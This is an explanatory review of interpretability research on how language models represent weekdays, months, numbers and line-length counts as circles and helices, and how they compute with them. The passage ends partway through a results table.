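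Engels and colleagues found these clusters by eye, before using the two indices. They then averaged both indices over several planes of each cluster and ranked all 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by *S* × (1 − *M*). The days came 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. With another way of combining the indices, they came 8th, 105th and 12th. The definition therefore agrees fairly well with what the researchers picked out, but anyone who started from the ranking would have had to look through many other clusters first. Engels and colleagues don't know whether the other high-scoring clusters are features they failed to interpret.

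### Calendar sums

To test whether language models use the rings, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Pairing each of the seven days with durations of one to seven days gave 49 prompts, and pairing each of the twelve months with durations of one to twelve months gave 144. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than the others.

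| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clear rings of days and months but does no better than guessing when it has to calculate with days or months. The rings therefore don't imply that a model can use them to calculate. GPT-2 might still use them for something else, such as predicting which day a text will mention next.

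The other two models make different kinds of errors. In the prompt-by-prompt results, 13 of Mistral's 18 wrong days are one day too early, and 17 of its 19 wrong months are one month too early. Mistral also failed all seven prompts that ask for the day seven days later, although the answer is the day in the question. Llama answered Tuesday or Thursday in 18 of its 20 errors on days, often far from the right answer. Mistral's near misses suggest that it has some access to the order of the calendar, but many methods of calculation could give an answer one step too early. Both models also fail when the same problem appears as plain modular arithmetic, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

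### Moving a day around the ring

The intervention starts by locating a ring at the position of the day's name. Engels and colleagues keep the first five principal components of the activations there, so that a matrix *W* turns each activation *x* into five numbers. They then fit a second matrix, *P*, that turns these five numbers into two. They choose *P* so that day α lands as close as possible to its place on a circle:

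$$\mathrm{circle}(\alpha)=\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\ \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

They call this a circular probe. A close fit is weak evidence that the model represents the days in a circle, because the researchers supply the target circle and using five components gives the fit a lot of freedom.

To change the day from α to α′, they replace the activation with

$$x^{*}=\bar x+W^{\top}P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha')-PW\bar x\big)$$

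where *x̄* is the average activation over all the prompts and *P*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *P*, converts a position in the plane back into principal components. (The paper prints the last term without *PW*, but the sizes match only with it.) The new activation is the average with one piece of information added, the position of the new day on the ring. Without the averaging, the model could still read the original day from a second copy elsewhere in the activation.

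For example, the researchers could run the model on "Two days from Monday is", move Monday's point to Friday, and see whether the model now prefers Sunday to Wednesday. They tried every prompt with every other starting day or month, for a total of 294 experiments on days and 1,584 on months at each layer of Mistral and Llama. They subtracted the new answer's score from the original answer's score, so a negative result means the new answer scored higher.

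In the early layers, placing a new point on the ring had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average difference on the weekday prompts was −2.58, or odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the new answer over the original. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention heads copy the day to the end of the prompt.

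Intervening on the ring also usually worked better than replacing all five principal components with those from the other prompt. The comparison was uneven, though, because the five-component intervention left the rest of the activation unchanged, and information about the original day there could still have affected the model's answer. The ring intervention removed that information by replacing the rest of the activation with an average.

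These results are relevant to the claim that the model uses the ring, since the later layers can get which day the question is about from the two coordinates alone. They don't show that the model needs the ring, because Engels and colleagues didn't try deleting only the plane. An average score difference also doesn't measure how often the model's top answer changed.

Engels and colleagues then tried the intervention in a plane from their search, which they had found at layer 8 of Mistral by clustering the vectors of an SAE trained on general text. Activations from the calendar prompts also formed a ring in this plane. A circular probe restricted to it gave an average difference of −2.01, not much weaker than the ordinary probe's −2.58. When they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the ordinary one had no effect (0.029), but the one from the SAE plane still gave −2.32. The ordinary probe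 had probably fitted details specific to layer 8. The SAE plane is better evidence that the model itself uses the ring, because they found it without any calendar prompts and its probe worked at layer 6 without refitting.

Engels and colleagues also moved the point off the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles at each of 21 distances from the centre, from zero to twice the normal radius, and recorded which day the model ranked highest. From maps of these results, they conclude that the angle encodes the day. This supports the claim that the model uses the circle, and makes it less likely that the model recognises only seven exact points. But it does not show whether the model adds angles or uses the angle only to identify the day.

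The researchers also found that the correct answers form a clear ring at layer 25 of Mistral, at the last word of the prompt. The leading principal components there show no obvious pattern. The ring appeared after they used regression to remove everything that the starting day or the number of days could explain on its own, leaving only what depends on the combination of the two. They suggest that the model might use something like the clock or pizza algorithm, though a model that calculated the answer another way would still have to name a day and might use a ring for that. Later work has found signs of ordinary base-10 addition on such prompts.

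The experiments give only indirect evidence of symmetry. The circular probe spaces the days equally around a circle, and its success suggests that a rotation in its coordinates moves each day roughly to the next.

### Very early on Monday

The calendar prompts and their answers name whole days, so they can't show whether the points between the days mean anything. In Mistral's SAE plots, "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. This suggests the points might have meaning, but a weekend includes both days rather than falling between them, and a blend of the two would land in the same place.

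Engels and colleagues tested whether the circle of weekdays was continuous, using phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They plotted Mistral's layer 30 activations for these phrases in the plane of the first two principal components of the activations for the plain weekdays. The early version of each day shifted towards the day before, and the late version towards the day after. They got similar results with "morning" and "evening".

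"Very early" shifts every day towards the previous day on the ring, so the effect of the phrase depends on which day it describes. If it simply added the same vector to every activation, all seven days would shift in the same direction across the plot, which would move some forwards around the ring and others backwards.

Even so, the evidence for continuity is weak. It consists of plots of a small set of phrases, with no intervention, and work from 2026 has questioned it. The plots also come from layer 30 of 32, while interventions on the day's name lost their effect by about layer 17. So the ring that showed signs of continuity is not the one that Engels and colleagues showed the model uses.

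In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) moved an activation at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B step by step along straight lines between the centroids of neighbouring days, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and asked the model what day it was. The probability shifted smoothly from one day to the next. This shows that the activations affect the answer, but it is weak evidence that the midpoint means Wednesday night. A network's output changes continuously with its activations, so we would expect some gradual shift between almost any two centroids.

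### How an SAE splits up a ring

The search by Engels and colleagues depends on a cluster of dictionary vectors corresponding to one feature. Bhalla and colleagues examined when this holds, and described three ways in which an SAE can encode a curved shape (they use the word "manifold" loosely for these):

- In capture, a small fixed group of vectors spans the shape's subspace and is active at every point. Two vectors would be enough for a ring in a plane.
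- In shattering, each vector is active on its own patch, so moving around the ring means passing from one vector to the next.
- In dilution, many redundant vectors are active on overlapping patches, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of several known shapes, including the days, they added dictionary vectors one at a time and measured how much of the shape's variance the selected vectors explained. The average across shapes kept rising well after the number of vectors exceeded the number of dimensions the shapes occupy, which suggests dilution. In the weekday plots, different SAE features were strongest near different days, and the boundaries between these regions depended on the kind of SAE. Someone who examined these features one at a time would see detectors for particular days and miss the ring.

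The features must therefore be regrouped. Cosine similarity may fail here because vectors that span a subspace together can be perpendicular, and vectors for distant patches can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features are active together. They record only whether each feature *i* is active (*s*ᵢ = 1) or not (*s*ᵢ = −1), and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

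$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i\,s_i\Big)$$

The number *h*ᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* is active overall. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ measures the direct connection between features *i* and *j*. With all the other features held fixed, it is positive if the two tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent.

Negative couplings matter because two features for neighbouring patches of a ring may never be active together. Suppose a Monday feature and a Tuesday feature are each active on 1% of a million words. If they were independent, both would be active on about 100 words. If they are never active together, they are related, but a search for features that occur together would miss this. Capture should produce mostly positive couplings, shattering mostly negative ones, and dilution both kinds. Groups of features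 with strong couplings of either sign are candidates for a single shape.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on features for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three groups clearly, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is. Cosine similarity between the dictionary vectors did not. They conclude that membership of a manifold depends on which features are active together, not on the directions of their vectors.

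That conclusion is broader than the comparison supports, because the comparison used only the top three features for each shape. Three vectors spaced evenly around a ring are 120 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of −0.5, so they lack the chain of close neighbours that the original search relies on. The original search also found the days in both GPT-2 and Mistral. The comparison does show that cosine similarity can fail when only a few scattered vectors are available.

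The Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without using labels. It also found an unexpected group that tracks measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still describe the approach as unreliable, because features that respond to several things at once blur the couplings. They would prefer a new kind of SAE that treats a curved shape as its basic unit.

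They also compared different SAEs. Individual dictionary vectors matched poorly from one SAE to another, but the patterns of activity on inputs from a single shape matched well. The geometry therefore seems more stable than the individual vectors an SAE uses to represent it.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, avoid SAEs altogether. They divide the activation space into thousands of regions, and describe an activation in region *k* as

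$$x=\mu_k+W_k z_k+\text{noise}$$

where *μ*ₖ is the centre of the region and the ten numbers in *z*ₖ give the position within it. The method needs no labels. It does assume that each region is a cloud with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the researchers must fix the number of regions and of dimensions beforehand. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, broad concepts such as emotions covered several neighbouring regions. A large ring could be split in the same way, so somebody would again have to put the pieces together.

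### Methods that start from labels

If researchers already know which concept interests them, they can label every prompt with its value and look directly for the shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, also require a distance function, which says how far apart any two labels should be if the hypothesised shape is correct. For a circle of calendar dates, with the year running from 0 to 1, the distance between two dates is

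$$d=2\sin\big(\pi\min(\delta,\,1-\delta)\big)$$

where δ is the difference between the dates. Dates half a year apart are then at distance 2, the full width of the circle, and 31 December lies next to 1 January. The method finds the linear projection of the activations that best reproduces these distances, and measures its error on prompts that it did not use for fitting. Repeating this with lines, semicircles, clusters and other shapes makes it possible to compare hypotheses.

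Tiblias and colleagues found interpretable shapes that were consistent across several families of models, including circles for calendar dates. Their method can choose only among the shapes on its list, and they warn that different shapes often have similar errors, so they add statistical tests to distinguish the shapes. They report that adding noise to the fitted subspace harmed the models' answers, while equal noise in random subspaces had little effect. This suggests that the models use the information in that subspace, but it doesn't show that the circular shape matters, because the same noise would corrupt dates that were arranged differently.

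*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) gives a method for finding a concept's shape without a candidate curve. The researcher supplies a value for each text, a space in which the values lie (such as an interval of years or a map) and a flexible set of smooth functions on that space. The method searches for the functions that a linear readout of the activations can predict best, then finds the direction in which the model encodes each one. The functions and directions together give the shape. The theory assumes that the concept's contribution to an activation adds to everything else, and that the value is statistically independent of the rest of the text's meaning.

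Modell applied this approach to Llama 2 7B, using the release dates of about 29,500 songs, films and books and the locations of about 17,400 places in the United States. Moving activations along the recovered curve of years changed the release dates the model gave, which is evidence that the model uses the curve. The dates run from 1950 to 2020 with many works in between, so the data can constrain the curve along most of its length, whereas the seven weekday names would constrain a ring at only seven points.

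## What language models compute with curved representations: calendar sums and line breaks

When Engels and colleagues moved the point for a month to another place on its ring, Mistral and Llama tended to answer as though the question had named the new month. This doesn't show whether the models also add by moving around the ring or use it only to record which month the question names. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced the calculation in Llama 3.1 8B and found evidence that the model does the addition outside the ring. On their account, to find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

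### Circles for ordinary numbers

Researchers studying ordinary arithmetic had already found that the model represents numbers like the 8, the 6 and the 14 as points on circles. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes Llama 3 8B made when adding seven numbers. Most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong and the rest right. A model that stored each number as a distance along a line would more often miss by one or two.

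Levy and Geva therefore fitted a separate circular probe to each decimal digit. For 375, the units, tens and hundreds probes should read 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3 of a turn. The probes got every digit right for an average of 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B across all but the earliest layers. In most other bases the figure was below 20%, and a single circular probe for all the numbers up to 2,000 was right less than 1% of the time.

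They also moved one digit's point to the opposite side of its circle while Llama worked on prompts such as "375 + 0 =". Moving the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in only 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. This is far better than chance (0.1%), so the circles affect the model's answer, but the model evidently has other information about the number.

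Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed one formula for the whole number. They model the activation for a number *a* as

$$h_a = C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\Big]^{\top}$$

where *C* is a fitted matrix and each *T* is the period of one circle. A single circle combined with a line makes a helix, so they call this shape, with its four circles and one line, a generalised helix.

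To test the formula, they gave GPT-J, an older open model, an addition problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activation for that number with the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial of the same size. The circles without the line gave 6.83, so most of the useful information is periodic. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so it is unlikely that the formula is just flexible enough to fit anything.

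Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models use the clock algorithm to do addition on these circles. They have good evidence that GPT-J builds a helix for *a* + *b* from the helices for *a* and *b*, but they could not isolate the step that does this. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Feucht and colleagues later studied.

### Where the month and the offset meet

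Feucht and colleagues gave Llama questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour time, and plain sums such as "6+8=". They call the number of steps (six in the August question) the offset. Llama produces its answer at the last position of the prompt, so information about both the month and the offset must reach that position.

To find out when it arrives, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that looks for the part of an activation that carries one chosen quantity. Take the questions "two months after April" and "six months after October". If we could copy only the starting month from the second question into the first, the model should answer December, two months after October. DAS searches for a small set of directions that makes this happen. It replaces the first question's activation *h*ₒ with

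$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o)$$

where *h*_c is the activation from the second question and the columns of *R* are perpendicular directions of length one. Everything outside those directions stays as it was. The search leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts *R*, over thousands of pairs of questions, until the model gives the predicted answers. The score is the share of new pairs for which it does so.

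Each layer of Llama first moves information between positions with attention and then processes it with neurons. The researchers ran separate searches before and after the neurons of each layer. At layer 18 they got these scores at the last position:

| Task | Start, before the neurons | Offset, before the neurons | Answer, after the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
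| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The score for the starting month drops by about 80 points just after the neurons of layer 18, so these neurons seem to take in the month and the offset separately and output something that determines the answer.

The high scores are limited evidence of how the model normally works. For the month questions, *R* contains over 32,000 adjustable numbers, and the search can settle on any directions that produce the right output, whether or not the model normally relies on them. The model also answers only about 190 of the 288 month questions correctly, and the researchers built all their pairs from those, so the "new" pairs mostly recombine questions that the search had already used. The change within layer 18 is more convincing, because the same search, with just as many adjustable numbers, fails one step later.

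They then used circular probes to look for the ring, and found one at the name of the month or day throughout the model. At the last position, they could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the answer had become available. If the model added by rotating the ring, it should have had one at layer 18. But the probes searched only the five largest principal components, so they could have missed a faint ring at that layer. Engels and colleagues had found Mistral's ring of answers only after using regression to remove other information.

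### Swapping sums between questions

A better test uses the fact that 9 and 21 share the same point on a ring of months, since both mean September. Feucht and colleagues took the activation for a month question at layer 18 and copied it into an addition prompt, within the directions that DAS had found for the two tasks' answers. When they copied from "six months after August", the model tended to answer the addition prompt with 14, the sum of 8 and 6. Copying from questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, led the model to produce different numbers. The intervention never raised the probability of a month's name.

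It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were off by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that the model may leave the hundreds digit blank because calendar sums are always small. They also tried questions that Llama gets wrong, such as twenty months after October. In 63% of these interventions, the addition prompt revealed the correct sum (30 in this example). So in many cases the model adds correctly but fails when it converts the sum to a month.

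Copying in the other direction, from "6+8=" into an unrelated month question, should make the model answer February. On the month task, this worked about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention, and it worked at least 40% of the time on all three calendar tasks. These swaps are the strongest evidence for the account, because they don't depend on failing to find a ring.

The pattern of mistakes is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. If Llama added by turning a ring, passing December should make no difference. But it answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, and only 55% when the sum was larger. Larger offsets explain part of this gap, but the published figures imply that even with offsets of up to twelve months, accuracy on questions that pass December was only about two thirds. However, on the prompts of Engels and colleagues, the closely related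 Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 questions right, and more than half of those pass December. The weakness therefore seems to depend on the wording of the question, the version of the model or the way of scoring.

### Six months after August, circle by circle

To see what form the sum takes, Feucht and colleagues trained Fourier probes on addition prompts alone. For each whole-number period up to 150, one probe predicts the cosine of the sum's angle on a circle with that period, and another predicts the sine. The probes worked well for periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. Periods 7 and 12, which would suit weeks and years, did not stand out. The researchers found the same decimal circles when they applied these probes to the calendar questions.

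On a circle of period *T*, the number *n* sits at 360*n*/*T* degrees. With August as 8, the example works out as follows:

| Period | August (8) | Six | Total angle | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | Leaves 4 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | Ends in 4 |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 14, 34, 54 and so on |
| 50 | 57.6° | 43.2° | 100.8° | 14, 64, 114 and so on |

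If the sum is below 100, only 14 fits every row. A later stage must then subtract 12 to get February. On a ring of months, by contrast, August is at 240 degrees and adding six months adds 180. The total is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or February, so no conversion is needed.

As in modular addition, using several circles protects the answer against noise. For example, 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of period 100, but they are on opposite sides of the circle of period 2.

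The researchers then used the probes to steer the model. For "four months after March", the sum is 7. To change it to 6, they moved the point on the circle of period 10 from 252 to 216 degrees, made the matching changes on the other circles, and checked whether the answer changed from July to June. On average, the steering worked well for all the tasks, even though the researchers had never fitted the probes to calendar questions.

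However, the steering worked only when they placed each point ten times as far from the centre as it had been, and even then the results varied. It mostly failed on "three months after January" but succeeded for most targets on "seven months after January". *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, the company that published the study, says that "the proof is in the steering", though a footnote calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". The footnote is more accurate, because an activation far outside its normal range can change the output in ways that normal activations don't. The targets for months also ran only from 1 to 12, so the steering, unlike the swaps, didn't test the conversion of 14 to February.

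### The neurons that add

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons in layer 18 that write mainly into the directions DAS had found for the answers to addition prompts. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. These included nearly all the neurons that stood out in the same way for calendar questions. The researchers set these 28 to zero, and in a separate test set all the other neurons in the layer to zero.

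| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The last two columns of results show that removing the 28 neurons did much more harm than removing over 99% of the layer's neurons. The harm is therefore unlikely to be just the general effect of removing important-looking neurons. The researchers had chosen the 28 for their role in addition, so the calendar results are a fair test of whether calendar tasks use the same neurons. Accuracy without the 28 is still well above chance, so other parts of the model must contribute to the answer.

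Each neuron multiplies two readings of the activation and writes the product along a fixed direction, so the model can directly form the products of waves that the clock algorithm needs. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting point and the other mainly on the offset. In one such neuron, one reading is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5.

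The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. For example, neurons that repeat every five steps write to the circle of period 5. Within a group, the neurons' outputs add up to a vector that points to roughly the right place on the circle, though no single neuron gives the right angle. Two neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even. Removing just those two moved probability from the correct month to the neighbouring months, as we would expect if the small circles keep nearby numbers apart.

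This gives more detail than Kantamneni and Tegmark did about how the model computes the sum, but it isn't a derivation from the weights like the one for the small networks. For plain addition, all 28 neurons mix the two inputs in both of their readings, so the division of labour applies only to the calendar tasks.

### How the ring can matter without doing the sum

These results don't contradict those of Engels and colleagues, because the two studies intervened at different positions and stages. Engels and colleagues moved the point representing the month, at the position of the month's name, in the earlier layers. Feucht and colleagues found that copying activations at that position changes the answer only until about layer 17. The model copies the offset to the last position at around layer 15, and it seems to copy the month there just before the neurons of layer 18 combine the two.

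Suppose a model is asked which month is six months after August, and someone moves August's point to October on the ring of months in an early layer. If the model adds on decimal circles, it will later convert October to 10, add 6 to get 16, and answer April. It will also answer April if it adds by rotating the ring. So the ring can carry the month named in the question to later layers without being where the model does the sum.

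Nobody has traced how a position on the ring becomes an 8. The ring in layers 22 to 25 is also unexplained, because Feucht and colleagues left the conversion from the sum to the answer for future work.

### Where the account is incomplete

The weekdays fit least well. When the researchers copied sums from weekday questions into addition prompts, the results were 4 too high if Monday is 1, as though Monday were 5. But steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the week has no single agreed numbering, and they say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

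For weekdays, the model mainly uses periods 2, 5 and 10, which give only the last digit of the sum. These periods can't distinguish sums of 2, 3 and 4 from sums of 12, 13 and 14, which stand for different days. Yet the reported accuracies mean that the model correctly answered at least 5 of the 6 questions with sums of 2 to 4, and at least 15 of the 21 with sums of 12 to 14, so it must have some other way to tell them apart.

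Feucht and colleagues studied one model and one kind of question. They didn't test steps backwards ("four months before July") or questions about the distance between two dates, and they warn that other models may work differently. The 28 neurons also mattered on reworded questions, but the model did much worse on some of those even with the neurons in place. When the question asked for the month of a birthday, its accuracy was 51%, and it fell to 34% without the 28 neurons.

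Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tried to improve the same model by making its circular representations more regular. They extended the month questions to sums of up to 96, on which Llama scored 36.3%. They then trained a small set of extra weights in an early layer, only to push the activations at layer 18 towards perfect circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, for the month and the offset. With no feedback on the model's answers, this training raised accuracy to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training on the correct answers.

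They take this as support for the decimal account, but a second experiment complicates it. When they copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy barely moved, from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the gain. So training aimed at the circles must also have improved something else. Copying the circles may have helped so little because the original model often added correctly already and failed at the conversion, which cleaner inputs to the addition would do little to fix.

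### Counting characters along a curve

The second case is about line breaks. Many documents, such as old emails and source code, break their lines at a fixed width, so a language model that continues one has to predict when the next break comes. The model receives the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, without being given the number of characters in each. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, solves this problem.

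In their running example, the lines are about 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", followed by a full stop, and with the space before it this takes ten characters. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line, though it wouldn't need to if the next word were "tin".

The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations after layer 2 for each number of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. The curve looks like a helix when plotted in the first three components.

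A straight-line readout can also predict the count, explaining 98.5% of the variance. From that result alone, one would conclude that the model stores the count along a line. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the curve has two advantages over a line. It keeps neighbouring counts apart without making the activations for large counts enormous, and a matrix can rotate it.

Two interventions show that the model uses these six dimensions. Deleting them substantially worsened the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, the researchers replaced, within the six dimensions, the average for 42 characters with the averages for other counts, and the probability of a line break changed accordingly.

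The model builds the curve from several attention heads. In the first layer, each important head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The head converts the resulting rough token count to characters, at about four per token, and adjusts for long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but these lines point in different directions and the sum of the outputs is curved. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an *R*² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

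### Turning one curve to meet another

The model also needs the line width. At each line break, it uses a similar curve to store the length of the line that just ended. An attention head then has to compare the current count *i* with the width *k*.

A head decides how much to attend to an earlier position by multiplying the current activation by one matrix and the earlier activation by another, and taking the dot product of the results. If the count and the width were single numbers, this could only give a multiple of *i* × *k*, which grows with both and has no peak where they are close. On a circle it can have a peak. Suppose each character turns the point by an angle θ, and the head's matrices turn the count's point forward by a further ε characters. The dot product is then

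$$\cos\big(\theta\,(i+\varepsilon-k)\big)$$

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. With ε = 5, the head responds most at 45 characters on a line of 50 and at 75 on a line of 80, so one head can serve every width.

This circle simplifies the real curve, but the measurements show the same effect. Before the head acts, the cosine similarity between the directions for count and width peaks at only about 0.25, when the two numbers are equal. After the head's matrices are applied, it peaks close to 1, when the count is slightly smaller than the width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern. The mechanism needs an approximate symmetry, because the same matrices have to shift every count along the curve by a similar number of characters.

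One such head can't distinguish every number of remaining characters. The first of the three that Gurnee and colleagues describe, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. The other two use different shifts and vary most over other ranges, so the sum of all three outputs distinguishes values across the whole range. Plotted in two dimensions, these sums form an evenly spaced curve. The researchers also deleted and replaced the model's representation of this number, with results like those for the count.

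Near its end, the model represents the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the likely next word in almost perpendicular subspaces. When the two representations are added, a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word is too long from those where it fits. On real text, the boundary that the researchers fitted to averages ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91). They think the full decision is more complicated, partly because some words consist of several tokens.

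The researchers also used their account to find text that disrupts the model's line-break predictions. Some of the heads that attend to the last line break also respond to the characters "@@", which mark positions in files that list changes to code. When the researchers put "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, these heads divided their attention and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect, and the few that did serious damage were mostly pairs used in code. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to do more damage. This evidence is valuable because the researchers changed only the text, which avoids the worry that an artificial activation produced the effect.

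### Features and curves as two descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues first found the character count using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder variant that covers several layers. Ten of its features respond to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65, which get wider as the count grows. At most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths give the position between them. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks.

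The researchers regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. In the feature description, features for the count interact with features for the width through a table of weights. In the curve description, an attention head turns one curve to line up with another. Both can be accurate, but the feature description needs many more parts, and the researchers call the extra effort of understanding them a "complexity tax". Curve detectors in image networks allow a similar simplification, since the table of weights between them depends only on the angle between two detectors.

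The curve is the shorter description, but it was harder to find. The team made little progress with probes and interventions at first, because they didn't know that the model represents the character count and the line width separately, or that it stores the width only at line breaks. They learned both facts from the features. To draw the curve, they then needed a quantity they could calculate for every token, which is easy for a character count but would be hard for a vaguer concept. Their interventions don't favour either description, because replacing the average activation for one count with the average for another changes both the point on the curve and which features are active.

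Llama 3.1 8B also represents the character count on a curve, in this case a helix. Todd and colleagues pushed the helix towards an ideal shape, which reduced the average error in the position of line breaks from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct answers reduced it further, to 4.6. The heads that turn the curve may be less widespread. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for such heads in several open models on four tasks that involve ordered quantities. The amount of turning varied greatly between models, even when probes could read the quantities equally well, and no model showed much turning for the depth of nested brackets.

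Some comparisons may not need a curve. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) presents evidence from interventions that Qwen, another open model, uses linear representations when it compares two numbers. To tell which number is larger, a model can subtract one position on a line from another and check the sign. But a head that has to respond most strongly when about five characters remain, and less when there are twenty or none, needs a response that peaks, which a dot product of two positions on a line cannot provide.

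## Whether points between the weekdays mean anything

The ring of weekdays rests on only seven averages, unlike the curve of character counts. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent Monday night, uncertainty between the two days, or nothing. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that such points represent time of day, since phrases such as "very early" and "very late" moved each day slightly towards its neighbours. In 2026, two groups tested these points by steering, which means moving an activation gradually along a path and recording how the output changes. Both worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. One group saw the answers change smoothly around the ring, while the other saw them change in seven steps.

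### Steering near the output

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked the model 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They recorded the activations at layer 28 of 32, at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers, and kept the first 64 principal components. They then averaged these activations over questions with the same correct answer to get seven centroids. They joined the centroids with a spline, a smooth curve built from cubic pieces that passes through each centroid, and called the resulting closed curve the activation manifold.

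They fitted a second curve, the behaviour manifold, to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. To measure how far apart two such lists *p* and *q* are, they use the Hellinger distance:

$$d_H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

The Hellinger distance between two lists of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. Suppose the model always gives the correct day 90% and each of its neighbours 5%. The outputs for Monday are then 0.76 from those for Tuesday, 0.97 from those for Wednesday, and 1 from those for Thursday. The outputs get their calendar order from the small probabilities on neighbouring days, without which every pair of days would be 1 apart.

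Wurgaft and colleagues first checked whether distances along one curve match distances along the other. They then steered the model between each pair of days by moving the activation from one centroid to the other through 50 points, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 questions. They scored each path by its total deviation from the behaviour manifold, using a measure closely related to the Hellinger distance. They did the same for months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

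| Task | Correlation with behaviour, along the curve | Correlation with behaviour, straight line | Deviation, along the curve | Deviation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
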